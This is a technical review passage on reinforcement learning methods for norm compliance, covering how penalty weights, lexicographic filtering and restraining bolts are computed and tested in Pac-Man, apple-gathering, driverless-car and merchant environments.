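The Pac-Man experiment in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, which Emery Neufeld published in 2022, is now mainly of historical interest. The game used a five-by-three grid with 11 food pellets, one ghost that moved at random, and one power pellet that made the ghost temporarily edible. Pac-Man gained 500 points for eating all the food, lost 500 if the ghost caught him, and lost 1 point per step. The best possible score without eating the ghost was 599.

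The ethical rule was a duty to be benevolent. Under further rules, eating a person was not benevolent, and eating the blue ghost counted as eating a person. A theorem prover used these rules to check whether each move was a violation, and the agent received a penalty if it was. The full results also cover an agent with no ethical term that relied on the supervisor to block forbidden moves during the test games.

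| Agent | Supervisor in test games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ethical term | No | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Weighted penalty | No | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| No ethical term | Yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Weighted penalty | Yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The penalty alone reduced the number of ghosts eaten by five sixths, which is still well short of the near-zero level that the theorem guarantees for an optimal policy. With both the penalty and the supervisor, the agent ate one ghost in 1,000 games, by accident, when Pac-Man collided with it just as he ate the power pellet.

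The size of the game helps explain why learning was incomplete. The agent stored a separate estimate for every move in every situation. Pac-Man and the ghost can each be on any of 15 squares, and each of the 11 pellets may or may not remain, which gives up to 460,800 situations before counting whether the ghost is edible. Many of these can never occur, but 9,000 training games would still have left the agent with little experience of many others.

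The supervisor worked badly on its own because the agent hadn't learned to plan around the forbidden moves. Neufeld compares the agent to a car that learns a private road is closed to it only when it gets there, and then has to turn back.

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* also describes tests in a larger maze with two ghosts, one blue and one orange. The agent estimated values from a small set of features, such as the number of ghosts nearby, instead of storing a value for each situation. After only 300 training games, the penalty reduced the total number of ghosts eaten per game by 98%, from about 1.67 to 0.034. The average score fell from 1,545.91 to 1,228.40. An agent that put ethics strictly first stayed where it started, because it could never break the rule there.

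The features caused a different kind of failure when Neufeld changed the rules to permit eating blue ghosts. The agent kept avoiding both colours because its features didn't distinguish them. Once Neufeld gave it a separate feature for each colour, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts per game and 0.020 orange ones. No weight could have produced this result with the original features, because the agent could not represent the intended policy.

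### Later results with deep learning

In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues returned to Pac-Man with neural networks and far more training. Their maze had 55 food pellets, two ghosts and two power pellets. Agents without an ethical term ate about 3.7 of a possible four ghosts per game. The researchers ran 100 trials with penalties between 50 and 5,000 for eating a ghost, and chose a penalty of 1,637. They then trained 20 agents with each of two standard algorithms and tested every agent over 10,000 games.

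| Algorithm | Ghosts eaten, no penalty | Ghosts eaten, with penalty | Games won, with penalty | Score, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 3.7116 | 0.0089 | 93.06% | 868.94 |
| PPO | 3.6440 | 0.0048 | 89.23% | 838.69 |

Without the penalty, the average scores were about 1,490 and 1,498. Much of the loss was unavoidable, because four ghosts are worth 800 points and an agent that eats none can score at most 995.

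Accidental collisions can raise the penalty needed well above the 200 points a ghost is worth, so a penalty of 1,637 is not necessarily excessive. Suppose that keeping away from an edible ghost lowers the score by 10 points and prevents a collision in one game out of 100. The agent gains from this only if 0.01 × (penalty − 200) exceeds 10, which requires a penalty above 1,200. In the trials, violations and scores both fell as the penalty rose and then levelled off, so a penalty larger than necessary reduced the score little further within the range tested.

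The shortfall bound is far looser than these results. The DQN agents' average score is a rough estimate of the ethical-optimal score, and the largest possible score, 1,795, is about 926 points higher, ignoring discounting. With a penalty of 1,637 and no training error, the bound therefore allows the agent to eat up to 0.57 ghosts per game, more than 60 times as many as the DQN agents ate.

Even after millions of training steps, the agents still committed some violations. Some of these may be collisions that no player could avoid, but not all of them, because agents that learned from images of the game with DQN ate only 0.0009 ghosts per game, about a tenth as many as the DQN agents that learned from a list of features. Since violations had already levelled off as the penalty rose, better learning is more likely than a larger penalty to remove the avoidable ones.

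## Computing a sufficient weight

Neufeld and colleagues found their Pac-Man penalty by running 100 trials. Such a search can find a weight that works well, but it doesn't show where the threshold lies. In 2021, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues published an algorithm that calculates the threshold before any agent starts to learn.

### The 2021 embedding algorithm

The algorithm starts from a finite environment with separate rewards for the task, for norms and for praise, and produces the same environment with a single reward. It has four steps:

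1. List every policy that is optimal for some weights of the form (1, w, w), where the task has weight 1 and norms and praise share the weight w. These policies make up part of the convex hull, the set of policies that are optimal for at least one choice of weights.
2. Pick out the policies on the list with the highest ethical value.
3. Find the weights at which those policies outscore all the others on the list, from every state.
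4. Set w slightly above the lowest limit that works, and pay the agent r + w·e at every step.

The first step can leave out policies that are never optimal. At any weight, some policy on the list has the highest score, so a policy that beats the others on the list also beats those left out. For example, the delivery robot may start at either of two gates. Crossing the bed only from the front gate does as much harm as crossing only from the side gate but earns less, so it is never optimal and its threshold doesn't matter.

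The second step uses only ethical value, but it still finds the policy the designers want, which is the ethical policy that is best at the task. Every policy on the list has the highest score at some weight. If two policies have the same ethical value, the one with less task value scores lower at every weight, so it is never on the list.

In the third step, each comparison gives an inequality that rearranges to "w is greater than the exchange ratio". With n policies on the list and |S| states, there are at most n·|S| inequalities. They share a single unknown, so the largest ratio settles the matter. (Several ethical values with separate weights would call for linear programming.)

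As published, this step requires the ethical-optimal policy to have a strictly higher value than the others from every state, which is too strong. A robot that crosses the bed only from the side gate behaves perfectly when it starts at the front gate. From there it has the same value as the ethical-optimal robot at every weight, so no weight satisfies the inequality. Designers should skip comparisons in which the two policies have the same values. The problem doesn't arise in the Public Civility Game, where Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues check only the initial state.

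The fourth step adds a margin of 0.01 to the game's threshold of 0.70. The Ethical policy's lead over the Regimented policy, which sets the threshold, is the margin times the Regimented policy's ethical shortfall, or 0.01 × 2.4 = 0.024 points. An agent whose estimates are off by more than that could easily settle on leaving the garbage where it is. A margin of 0.1 would make the lead ten times as large.

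### Convex hull value iteration

The first step requires most of the work. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues adapt convex hull value iteration, a method Barrett and Narayanan introduced in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (2008) to find the optimal policies for all weights at once.

Ordinary value iteration keeps one number for each state, an estimate of the best value attainable from there, and repeatedly updates it with the Bellman equation. Convex hull value iteration instead keeps a set of value vectors for each state. With a task reward and a single ethical term, each vector is a pair (V0, Ve).

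The delivery robot with one gate has two policies. The update works backwards from the door:

- At the corner, the only move leads to the door and earns 10 points, so the set is {(10, 0)}.
- At the gate, crossing the bed ends the episode with (10, −0.5).
- Taking the path earns nothing at first and then 0.9 times what the corner offers, which is (9, 0).

The set for the gate is therefore {(10, −0.5), (9, 0)}. The method keeps both pairs because the first is best at weights below 2 and the second at weights above 2.

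Suppose the robot can also wait at the gate for a step. Waiting adds (9, −0.45) and (8.1, 0) to the set, which are the two existing pairs multiplied by 0.9. Neither beats (9, 0) at any positive weight, so the method discards them. Without this pruning, the set would grow with every round of updates.

Chance requires one more operation. If the robot starts at the front gate or the side gate with equal probability, the method averages each pair from one gate with each pair from the other. The side gate offers (10, −0.5) and (6.56, 0), so there are four averages:

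(10, −0.5), (9.5, −0.25), (8.28, −0.25) and (7.78, 0)

Removing the third pair leaves the other three as the hull. The largest exchange ratio between the last pair and the others is 6.88, the same threshold that the elimination argument gave.

Barrett and Narayanan prove that pruning early never removes a pair that is needed later. For a fixed weight, the best average combines the best pair from each gate, so a pair that is never the best at its gate, whatever the weight, can't contribute to a best average. After every round, the best pair in each set for a given weight therefore has exactly the score that ordinary value iteration would have reached using that weight alone. This means the method converges in as few rounds as ordinary value iteration.

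However, each round takes longer. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give the total running time as O(n log n) times that of ordinary value iteration, where n is the number of policies on the hull. With 1,000 policies, it takes roughly 10,000 times as long. Restricting the weights to (1, w, w) reduces this time by making n smaller. For d separate rewards, Barrett and Narayanan give a general bound of O(n^(2⌊d/2⌋)), which grows quickly with d, but they note that faster methods exist for two or three rewards.

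The number n is hard to predict. In the worst case, every deterministic policy is optimal for some weight, and the method has to keep track of all of them. In practice, n can be small. Barrett and Narayanan tested a game in which an agent collects two resources while avoiding enemies, and found only six policies that were optimal for some non-negative weights.

### Solving the problem before training

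Each update uses the probabilities of the next states, so designers need a complete model of the environment. The second step identifies the ethical-optimal policy, so by the time designers know the weight, they already have that policy and could install it in the robot instead of training it.

Barrett and Narayanan suggest that the same technique could work with algorithms that learn from experience, provided the algorithms can learn about one policy while following another. Designers would then not need to know the probabilities in advance. They would still have to collect the experience, including violations, and solve the problem for a range of weights, which is harder than solving it for one.

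The reason to train an agent afterwards is that the designer of an environment may not control the agents in it. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) compares the problem to mechanism design, a branch of economics about setting rules for participants whose preferences the designer can't change. If the environment gave the task and ethical rewards separately, an agent's owner could train it on the task reward alone. When the environment gives only the sum, any standard algorithm that finds the optimum produces ethical behaviour, and the owner doesn't need a method for handling two objectives.

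This argument is good when the designer controls the payoffs, as a regulator controls fines. It is weak when the owner can rewrite the reward function. When one team both designs the reward and trains the agent, the only benefit to that team is the convenience of using a standard algorithm.

### Weights for several agents

With several agents, the best behaviour for one can depend on what the others do, so "optimal policy" no longer has a clear meaning. The usual substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per agent, where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

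If one agent switches away from its intended policy while the others keep theirs, and the switch lowers its ethical value, then the switch doesn't raise its weighted return as long as w is at least the exchange ratio between the two policies. This is the same test as for a single agent, with the other agents treated as part of the environment. The 2023 method therefore runs the single-agent algorithm for each agent in turn, with the others held to their intended policies, and gives every agent the largest of the resulting weights. Giving agents different weights would also work, but Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues consider it unfair to offer some agents more reward for the same good deed.

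An equilibrium alone is a weak guarantee, because a game can have several and the agents may learn the wrong one. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues therefore aim for a dominant equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best whatever the others do, so an agent can learn it without taking the others into account. They prove that a large enough weight makes the intended policies dominant if each agent has a policy that is best for the ethical term whatever the others do, and is also best for the task among ethical policies.

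The calculation needs a further condition because it tests each agent only when the others behave well, and the resulting weight might be too small when they don't. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume that any weight that makes the intended policies an equilibrium also makes them dominant. They have in mind situations where a few agents can meet the whole ethical need, such as when any one passer-by can rescue a child drowning in a shallow pond.

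### The ethical gathering game

To test the method, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues adapted an apple-gathering game. Two agents move around a four-by-three grid with three cells where apples grow. When one of these cells is empty, it has a 5% chance of producing a new apple at each step. Each agent needs 10 apples to survive, but Agent 2 is more efficient and gets the apple whenever both reach it at the same time. Agents can also put apples into a shared donation box or take them out.

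An agent loses 1 point of task reward on each step that it has fewer than 10 apples. It gains 1 for each apple it obtains and loses 1 for each apple it donates. The ethical term subtracts 1 when an agent that has enough takes from the box, and adds 0.7 when an agent with more than enough donates to a box that isn't full. Such a donation changes the immediate score by 0.7w − 1, which is positive only if w exceeds about 1.43.

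The researchers computed weights for boxes that hold 1, 5 and 15 apples. For the five-apple box, Agent 1 needed a weight of 2.6 and Agent 2 a weight of 1.6, so both received 2.6. The weights for the other two boxes were 2.2 and 1.9. They then trained the agents with Q-learning for 60,000 episodes in each environment and ran 50 test games of 400 steps each. The table gives the average number of apples at the end.

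| Environment | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | In the box | Games in which both survive | Gini ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ethical term | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0 | 40% | 0.60 |
| Box for 1 apple, w = 2.2 | 15.5 | 27.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.28 |
| Box for 5 apples, w = 2.6 | 15.1 | 21.4 | 5.0 | 100% | 0.18 |
| Box for 15 apples, w = 1.9 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 100% | 0.08 |

The Gini ratio measures inequality and runs from 0, when both agents have the same number of apples, to 1, when one agent has them all.

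Agent 2 learned to secure its own 10 apples before donating its surplus. In one game with the five-apple box, it donated between steps 96 and 209, while Agent 1 took apples out between steps 97 and 181. The roles weren't fixed, since in a game with the largest box Agent 1 also donated once it had enough for itself.

A box that held one apple was enough to keep both agents alive. Larger boxes reduced inequality, but partly by taking apples out of use. With the largest box, Agent 1 finished with fewer apples than with the smallest, and about 15 unneeded apples were left in the box. The agents donated these apples because the ethical term rewards each donation, whether or not anyone benefits from it.

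The experiment is evidence that the computed weights work in this game, but it does not confirm the theorem. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues argue informally that each agent has a dominant policy: gather as many apples as possible, donate any surplus while there is room, and never take from the box without need. But "gather as many apples as possible" is a goal rather than a policy, and the best way to pursue it depends on what the other agent does. If two apples are equally close, for example, Agent 1 should go for the one that Agent 2 leaves alone. The agents also learned from a simplified description of the game, which cut more than 5 million possible states to 18,432 by recording, for example, only whether an agent had no apples, too few, exactly enough or a surplus. This simplification makes learning practical but weakens the guarantee that Q-learning finds the best policy.

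In a further test, the researchers gave the agents the two rewards separately and used an algorithm that ranks the objectives lexicographically. When the agents put the ethical reward first, both survived, though Agent 2 ended with about five fewer apples than under the weighted reward. When they put the task first, only Agent 2 survived. This illustrates the argument for giving agents a single combined reward, since the outcome otherwise depends on which objective an agent's owner puts first.

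Computing the weight took about an hour for each environment and training took 24 hours, so in a game this small the calculation adds little to the total time.

### Approximate weights for larger games

The weight cannot be calculated exactly when a game has too many states to list. Later work instead tests candidate weights by using each one to train agents with deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks estimate values or choose actions.

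*Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) uses a 16-by-32 grid with five agents, two of them efficient. Each agent saw only a nine-by-nine area. The researchers first trained the agents with a weight of 10, which they judged more than large enough, to obtain a reference policy. They then trained them with a weight of 0 and calculated the weight at which the two policies' scores cross. The values for one of the efficient agents were as follows.

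| Training weight | Task value | Ethical value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −164.65 | 15.33 |
| 0 | −125.33 | −0.28 |

The two scores are equal at a weight of about 2.5. This was the highest such weight for any agent, so the researchers added a small margin and retrained the agents with a weight of 2.6. The efficient agents' ethical values were at least as high as in the reference policy. All five agents survived in every test game, whereas at a weight of 0 there was no game in which all five survived. No agent committed an unethical act in 1,000 games.

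The crossing point compares a game in which everyone behaves ethically with one in which nobody does. But an equilibrium depends on what one agent would gain by keeping its apples while the others go on donating, so the final training run is needed to test the weight.

The search stopped at the first weight that worked, and a smaller one may well have been enough. At a weight of 2.6, the agent in the table raised its task value to −138.02 with no loss of ethical value, which suggests that the weight of 10 had kept it from learning the task well. If the policies learned at 2.6 had been the reference, the same calculation would have given a highest crossing point of about 1.48, close to the weight of 1.43 at which the ethical reward for a donation offsets the task reward it loses.

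If the first candidate fails, this method raises the weight by at least a fixed step δ and trains again. *An approximate process for designing ethical environments with multi-agent reinforcement learning*, an earlier account by Mayoral Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, gives the worst-case number of training rounds as the starting weight divided by δ. A starting weight of 10 and a step of 0.1 would mean up to 100 rounds.

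*An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) finds a sufficient weight by repeatedly halving an interval. It first obtains the reference policy with a new algorithm, MALPPO, which puts the ethical reward strictly first and so avoids training with a very large weight. The search then starts with the interval from 0 to 10. Each round trains agents with the midpoint as the weight and adds up all the agents' ethical values. If the total is within 4 points of the reference policy's total, the weight passes and the search continues in the lower half. Otherwise it continues in the upper half. Six rounds narrow the interval to less than 0.2.

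The search was tested on two versions of the game with five agents, a survival threshold of 40 apples and more than 10^64 possible states. An efficient agent picks up an apple on 85% of its attempts and an inefficient one on 15%. In the first version, the weights tested were 5, 2.5, 1.25, 1.875, 2.1875 and 2.34375. Only 5 and 2.5 passed, so the chosen weight was 2.5.

To check the result, the researchers trained new agents with a different algorithm, under which each agent learns independently.

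| Efficient agents | Chosen weight | Games in which all survive, w = 0 | Games in which all survive, chosen weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2.5 | 10% | 100% |
| 4 of 5 | 1.72 | 66% | 98% |

The search also showed that weights of 5 or more reduced task value while adding very little ethical value.

Adding up the ethical values can hide what happens to individual agents. In the version with four efficient agents, the total was almost the same as under the reference policy, but the one inefficient agent's ethical value fell from 0.83 to zero, and its task value fell from −7.93 to −18.10. That agent still nearly always survived. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues explain that the efficient agents had learned to gather faster and left less for the others.

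These approximate methods give up the exact 2021 algorithm's guarantee that every optimal policy at the chosen weight is ethical-optimal. They find a weight at which one algorithm, in one training run, learned behaviour close to a reference policy that is itself approximate. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting environment has no theoretical guarantee of ethical behaviour.

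The halving search also assumes that a weight of 10 is sufficient, and that every weight above the threshold passes while every weight below it fails. Nobody has proved either assumption for these games. The researchers trained once at each weight, and the search never returns to a half it has ruled out, so one unlucky run could make the final result wrong.

Rare violations are a more serious problem, because the test ignores any loss of ethical value smaller than its tolerance. If the delivery robot's shortcut has a one-in-a-million risk, the exact algorithm would set the weight above 1,000,000. The halving search could accept 2.5, because the shortcut would lower the total ethical value by only a millionth of a point.

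## Several ethical values in order of priority

A single weight is enough when designers can combine all their ethical concerns into one term. But if a taxi company wants its driverless cars to put safety first, comfort second and the task last, safety and comfort need separate weights.

Suppose a car can make a trip in three ways. Policy P brakes for pedestrians and keeps to smooth roads. Policy Q is just as safe but takes a bumpy shortcut. Policy R keeps to the smooth roads but doesn't brake at a crossing, so the ride is more comfortable and less safe. The table gives each policy's values relative to P, and its score at three pairs of weights for safety and comfort. The task always has a weight of 1.

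| Policy | Safety | Comfort | Task | Score at (4, 1) | Score at (4, 6) | Score at (20, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | −1 | 5 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| R | −1 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 14 | −2 |

The company wants P to score highest. At weights of 4 and 1, R already scores below P, but Q scores highest. A designer who eliminates policies one at a time would stop considering R and raise the comfort weight until Q also scores below P. At a comfort weight of 6, Q does score below P, but R now scores highest by a wide margin.

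With one weight this couldn't happen, because the ethical-optimal policy's lead over a policy with less ethical value only grows as the weight rises. Here, P's lead over R is the safety weight minus three times the comfort weight, so raising the comfort weight shrinks it. P wins only if both of these conditions hold:

comfort weight > 5

safety weight > 3 × comfort weight

The safety weight must therefore exceed 15, a figure that comparing P with R alone would never reveal.

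### Proving that suitable weights exist

In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (2023), Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues set out to prove that every finite problem has suitable weights for any strict ranking of values. They count the agent's own task as one of the values, called "achievement", and require only that it not come first. An ethical policy is then one that ranks first in the lexicographic order of all the values.

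This definition does not require any policy to be best on every part of the ethical term, because a finite problem always has a lexicographic optimum. Under the earlier definition, the robot that could water wilting plants only by driving over a rose bush had no ethical policy. Now, if norms rank above praise, leaving the plants unwatered counts as ethical.

The definition also uses the word "ethical" broadly. A car that is perfectly safe and comfortable but needlessly slow counts as unethical, because it falls short on achievement. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) discusses this use of achievement as an ethical value alongside an earlier Pac-Man agent that had no moral reward, and argues that without such a reward there is no basis for classifying the agent's behaviour as moral. Calling achievement an ethical value makes no difference to the weights, but it does affect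 what a guarantee of "ethical" behaviour means.

The 2023 proof sets the weights in order from lowest priority to highest. It finds a comfort weight that puts comfort ahead of the task, combines the two into a single objective, and then finds a safety weight that puts safety ahead of that combined objective. Because the safety weight is set last, no later step can change safety's priority.

However, the proof has a gap because its test for the comfort weight covers all policies, including unsafe ones. In the taxi example, R is the most comfortable policy, and it beats Q on comfort and task together at any comfort weight above 1.25. A comfort weight of 2 therefore passes the test. But at that weight Q scores 3 and P scores 0, and no safety weight can change this because P and Q are equally safe. One can close the gap by discarding every action that falls short on safety before choosing the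 comfort weight. Only P and Q then remain, and the comfort weight must exceed 5 for P to beat Q.

Another approach avoids the problem by returning to a single weighted sum. In their 2026 work on deep learning, Neufeld and colleagues cite a 1983 result by Sherali and Soyster that if the weights are successive powers of a number b, the lexicographic optimum has the highest sum when b is large enough. With a weight of b² for safety and b for comfort, P scores b − 5 more than Q and b² − 3b more than R, so P scores highest for any b above 5.

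The same reasoning applies to any finite problem. The intended winner's lead over another policy is a polynomial in b. Its leading coefficient is the difference between the two policies on the most important value where they differ, which is positive. The lead may rise and fall at first, but it stays positive once b is large enough. Since there are finitely many deterministic policies, some b is large enough for all of them, and one-at-a-time elimination works again.

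But powers of b grow quickly, and large weights make learning harder. With b = 5.1, the safety weight is about 26, although 15.4 would be enough. With five values ranked above the task, the top weight would be 5.1^5, or about 3,450.

### Solving for all the weights together

To find smaller weights, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use linear programming, a standard method for minimising a weighted sum of unknowns under linear constraints. As in the 2021 algorithm, they first find the policies that are optimal for some set of positive weights. They then sort these policies lexicographically and take the first as the ethical policy. Finally, they fix the achievement weight at 1 and use the linear program to find weights at which the ethical policy outscores each of the others by at least a small margin ε.

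In the taxi example with ε = 0.1, the comfort weight must be at least 5.1, and the safety weight must be at least 0.1 more than three times the comfort weight. The smallest allowed weights are 5.1 for comfort and 15.4 for safety.

The 2023 program may not find these smallest weights because it minimises the ethical policy's total score, on the assumption that providing rewards uses the designer's resources. When the ethical policy commits no violations and earns no praise, its score doesn't depend on the ethical weights, so all sufficient weights are equally good solutions. Neufeld and colleagues adapt the program to penalties and minimise the sum of the weights instead.

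Weights can be sufficient without following the ranking of the values. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate their definitions with four actions and three values, of which achievement is the least important. The table lists the actions from best to worst in the intended order. The paper uses the weights (100, 10, 1), but the smaller weights (0.2, 0.1, 1) also give the right action the highest score.

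| Action | First value | Second value | Achievement | Score at (100, 10, 1) | Score at (0.2, 0.1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a3 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 843 | 5.0 |
| a2 | 8 | 1 | −2 | 808 | −0.3 |
| a4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 253 | 3.9 |
| a1 | −1 | 5 | 4 | −46 | 4.3 |

The largest of the smaller weights is on achievement, and these weights rank the three losing actions in the reverse of the intended order. They still satisfy the linear program's conditions, which constrain only which action ranks first.

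### A driverless car with three values

The same thing happened in the main example of the 2023 paper. A car drives across a small grid to its destination, moving up to two cells at a time, while two pedestrians walk around and decide at random which crossing to use. The car loses 1 point of achievement on each step before arrival and gains 14 when it arrives. It loses 10 points of safety for hitting a pedestrian and 10 of comfort for driving over a bumpy area. The designers rank safety first, comfort second and achievement last.

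The algorithm found 14 policies that were optimal for some positive weights. The policy that did best on achievement alone scored 10 for achievement, −20 for comfort and −7.5 for safety. The ethical policy scored 6 for achievement and 0 for both comfort and safety. The linear program returned weights of 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety, and an agent trained with Q-learning learned the ethical policy.

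Safety is the most important value but has the smallest weight. This works because one policy is best on both safety and comfort, so the weights don't need to resolve a conflict between them. Each weight only needs to be large enough to keep the car from sacrificing the corresponding value for speed. The example is therefore a weaker test of the method than P, Q and R.

The weights could be dangerous if the environment changed. Hitting a pedestrian loses the car 5.5 points and driving over a bump loses it 7.5, so if roadworks forced it to do one or the other on otherwise equal routes, hitting the pedestrian would score higher. A safety weight of 10 would have prevented this without weakening the guarantee. No policy does better on safety than the ethical one, so the higher weight would only have increased its lead in score.

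In the journal version, published in 2026, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues keep the car and its three values. They report that the ethical behaviour changes with the order of the values, which makes this version a better demonstration of the method.

### The cost of adding values

Existing test environments rarely have more than three objectives, so in 2023 Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues measured computing time in WalkRoom, an artificial grid with one dimension per value. Each move along a dimension incurs a penalty on the corresponding value. They ran the algorithm 640 times, with two to nine values and two to nine cells along each side. The table gives average times for grids with seven cells per side.

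| Values | States | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

Of the 64 combinations of number of values and grid size, half took at most 10 seconds and 13 took more than 10 hours. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues conclude that computation time grows exponentially with the number of values. But in WalkRoom every new value also adds a dimension, which multiplies the number of states. From four to seven values, the time rose about 3,000-fold and the number of states 343-fold, so the time per state rose only about ninefold. If the size of the environment stayed fixed, adding a value might increase the time much less than it does in the table.

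Finding the optimal policies takes nearly all the computation time. With seven values, sorting and solving the linear program together took about a hundredth of a second. Designers who change the ranking need to repeat only those two steps.

### Ranking actions without weights

An agent can also apply the ranking directly. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld compares the weighted sum with thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, a method that Vamplew and colleagues simplified in 2011 from earlier work. The agent keeps two estimates for every action in every state: the total task reward and the total ethical term it can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. It chooses an action as follows:

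1. Replace every ethical estimate above a threshold C with C itself.
2. Keep only the actions with the highest resulting ethical estimate.
3. Among those, take the action with the highest task estimate.

If the ethical term contains only penalties, no estimate can exceed zero, so a threshold of zero changes nothing and ethics takes strict priority. Neufeld proves that the resulting policy is ethical-optimal whenever an ethical policy exists.

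A threshold slightly below zero allows some risk. For example, a self-driving car might never leave its garage because every trip carries a one-in-a-million risk of a collision. With a penalty of 1 and a threshold of −0.00001, staying in the garage and making the trip have the same ethical estimate after step 1, so the car chooses the trip for its task reward. Designers may find it easier to choose an acceptable risk than a weight. But the threshold applies only to future violations, so an agent that has just broken a rule is allowed as much risk as before.

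When there are several values, the agent repeats the filtering for each one, starting with the highest-ranked, as *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes. In the taxi example, the safety filter removes R and the comfort filter then removes Q, and there are no inequalities to solve. No weighted sum can reproduce a lexicographic order over all random mixtures, but *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) shows that an agent with ranked rewards still has a single policy that is best from every state.

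With a threshold of zero and exact estimates, the filter gives the same task and ethical values as a weighted sum with a sufficient weight. The two methods differ when no weight is sufficient. For example, the robot that could cut the corner of a flower bed by any amount would stay on the path under the filter, but would still cut the corner slightly under any finite weight.

The weighted penalty and the filter also differ when the estimates contain errors. With the penalty, the faulty sensor sent the delivery robot on a long detour only when the weight was very large, but the filter would discard the path for any recorded harm, however small. An agent with imperfect estimates can therefore do better with a moderate weight than with strict priority, even if its designers want ethics to come first.

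### Norms that apply after a violation

Some norms, which philosophers call contrary-to-duty obligations, apply only when another norm has been broken. In an example from AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a driver should keep 10 metres from the cars in front and behind. If the car behind comes closer than that, the driver should slow down to leave more space in front.

The delivery robot had a pair of norms like this. It must keep off the flower bed, but if it does enter, it must drive slowly. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the path. The robot can take a long detour with a task value of 2.06, cross the bed slowly for a value of 9, or cross it fast for a value of 10. The table compares a single penalty of 8 for any crossing with separate penalties of 8 for entering the bed and 2 for driving fast on it.

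| Route | Task value | Score with one penalty | Score with separate penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 2.06 | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| Slow crossing | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Fast crossing | 10 | 2 | 0 |

Both schemes rank the detour highest, so a test in this environment would not distinguish them. But if the detour is closed too, the robot with a single penalty races through the flower bed. The program in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* assigns equal penalties in such cases because the ban on every action except keeping off the bed overrides the duty to choose the less harmful crossing.

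Separate penalties avoid the problem, but their sizes still matter. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) points out that with any positive weights, breaking both norms carries a larger total penalty than breaking only the primary one. The robot is therefore penalized more for a fast crossing than for a slow one, but it may still prefer the fast one. If the penalty for speed were 0.5, for example, the fast crossing would score 1.5, which is still higher than the slow crossing's score. For the robot to prefer the slow crossing, the speed penalty must exceed the 1 point of task value that it gains by driving fast.

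### Penalties instead of rewards for compliance

Designers could instead reward the robot for obeying each norm. An existing technique, the restraining bolt, gives an agent extra reward whenever its behaviour satisfies a rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "this must eventually happen".

An agent can comply with many norms by doing nothing. Suppose the delivery robot, with its path clear again, earns w points for each step on which it stays off the flower bed. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting at the gate forever is worth 10w, while taking the path is worth 9 + 1.9w. The robot never delivers the parcel if w is above about 1.11, and it crosses the bed if w is below about 0.53, so only weights between the two work. According to AIhub's article, in some environments no reward works, and the agent either ignores the norms or puts off its task.

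*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) therefore penalises violations instead. Waiting at the gate then earns nothing, and the robot takes the path whenever the weight is high enough to keep it off the flowers. But designers still had to find the penalties by trial and error, which was especially awkward when norms conflicted.

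### Restraining bolts for ranked norms

In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues introduced ordered normative restraining bolts, a method that calculates the penalties from a ranking of the norms. Designers describe what counts as a violation of each norm, and a program translates each description into an automaton, a small machine that tracks the relevant events. For a norm such as "reach the market before sunset", the automaton records whether the agent has already been to the market, which the agent's current position doesn't show. When the agent violates a norm, it receives the penalty and the automaton resets so that it can detect another violation.

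Adding the automata's states to the agent's state makes every penalty depend only on the current state and action, as a Markov decision process requires. It also multiplies the number of states. Convex hull value iteration and a linear program then find the penalties with the smallest total that make the intended policy optimal, with the task always ranked last.

Neufeld and colleagues prove two main guarantees:

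- If every state offers an action that is best for all the norms at once, some policy minimises the violations of every norm.
- If norms conflict, some policy always satisfies the ranking, and every policy that is optimal under the computed penalties does so.

Both guarantees concern discounted counts, so later violations matter less.

The experiments used the simulated merchant, who gathers wood and ore to sell at a market. In the first experiment, the merchant's top priority was to reach the market before sunset, and its second was to stay out of dangerous areas. These norms conflicted because the merchant had to pass through a dangerous area to reach the market. The computed penalties were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The merchant crossed the first dangerous area, reached the market in time and avoided a second dangerous area, although crossing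 it would have yielded more resources.

As with the driverless car, the more important norm has the smaller penalty. Leaving discounting aside, crossing one dangerous area to meet the deadline adds 57.5 penalty points and avoids 15.5. The merchant therefore makes the journey only if it earns at least 42 more task points than staying home. If market prices fell far enough, the merchant would stay home under the same penalties and breach its most important norm.

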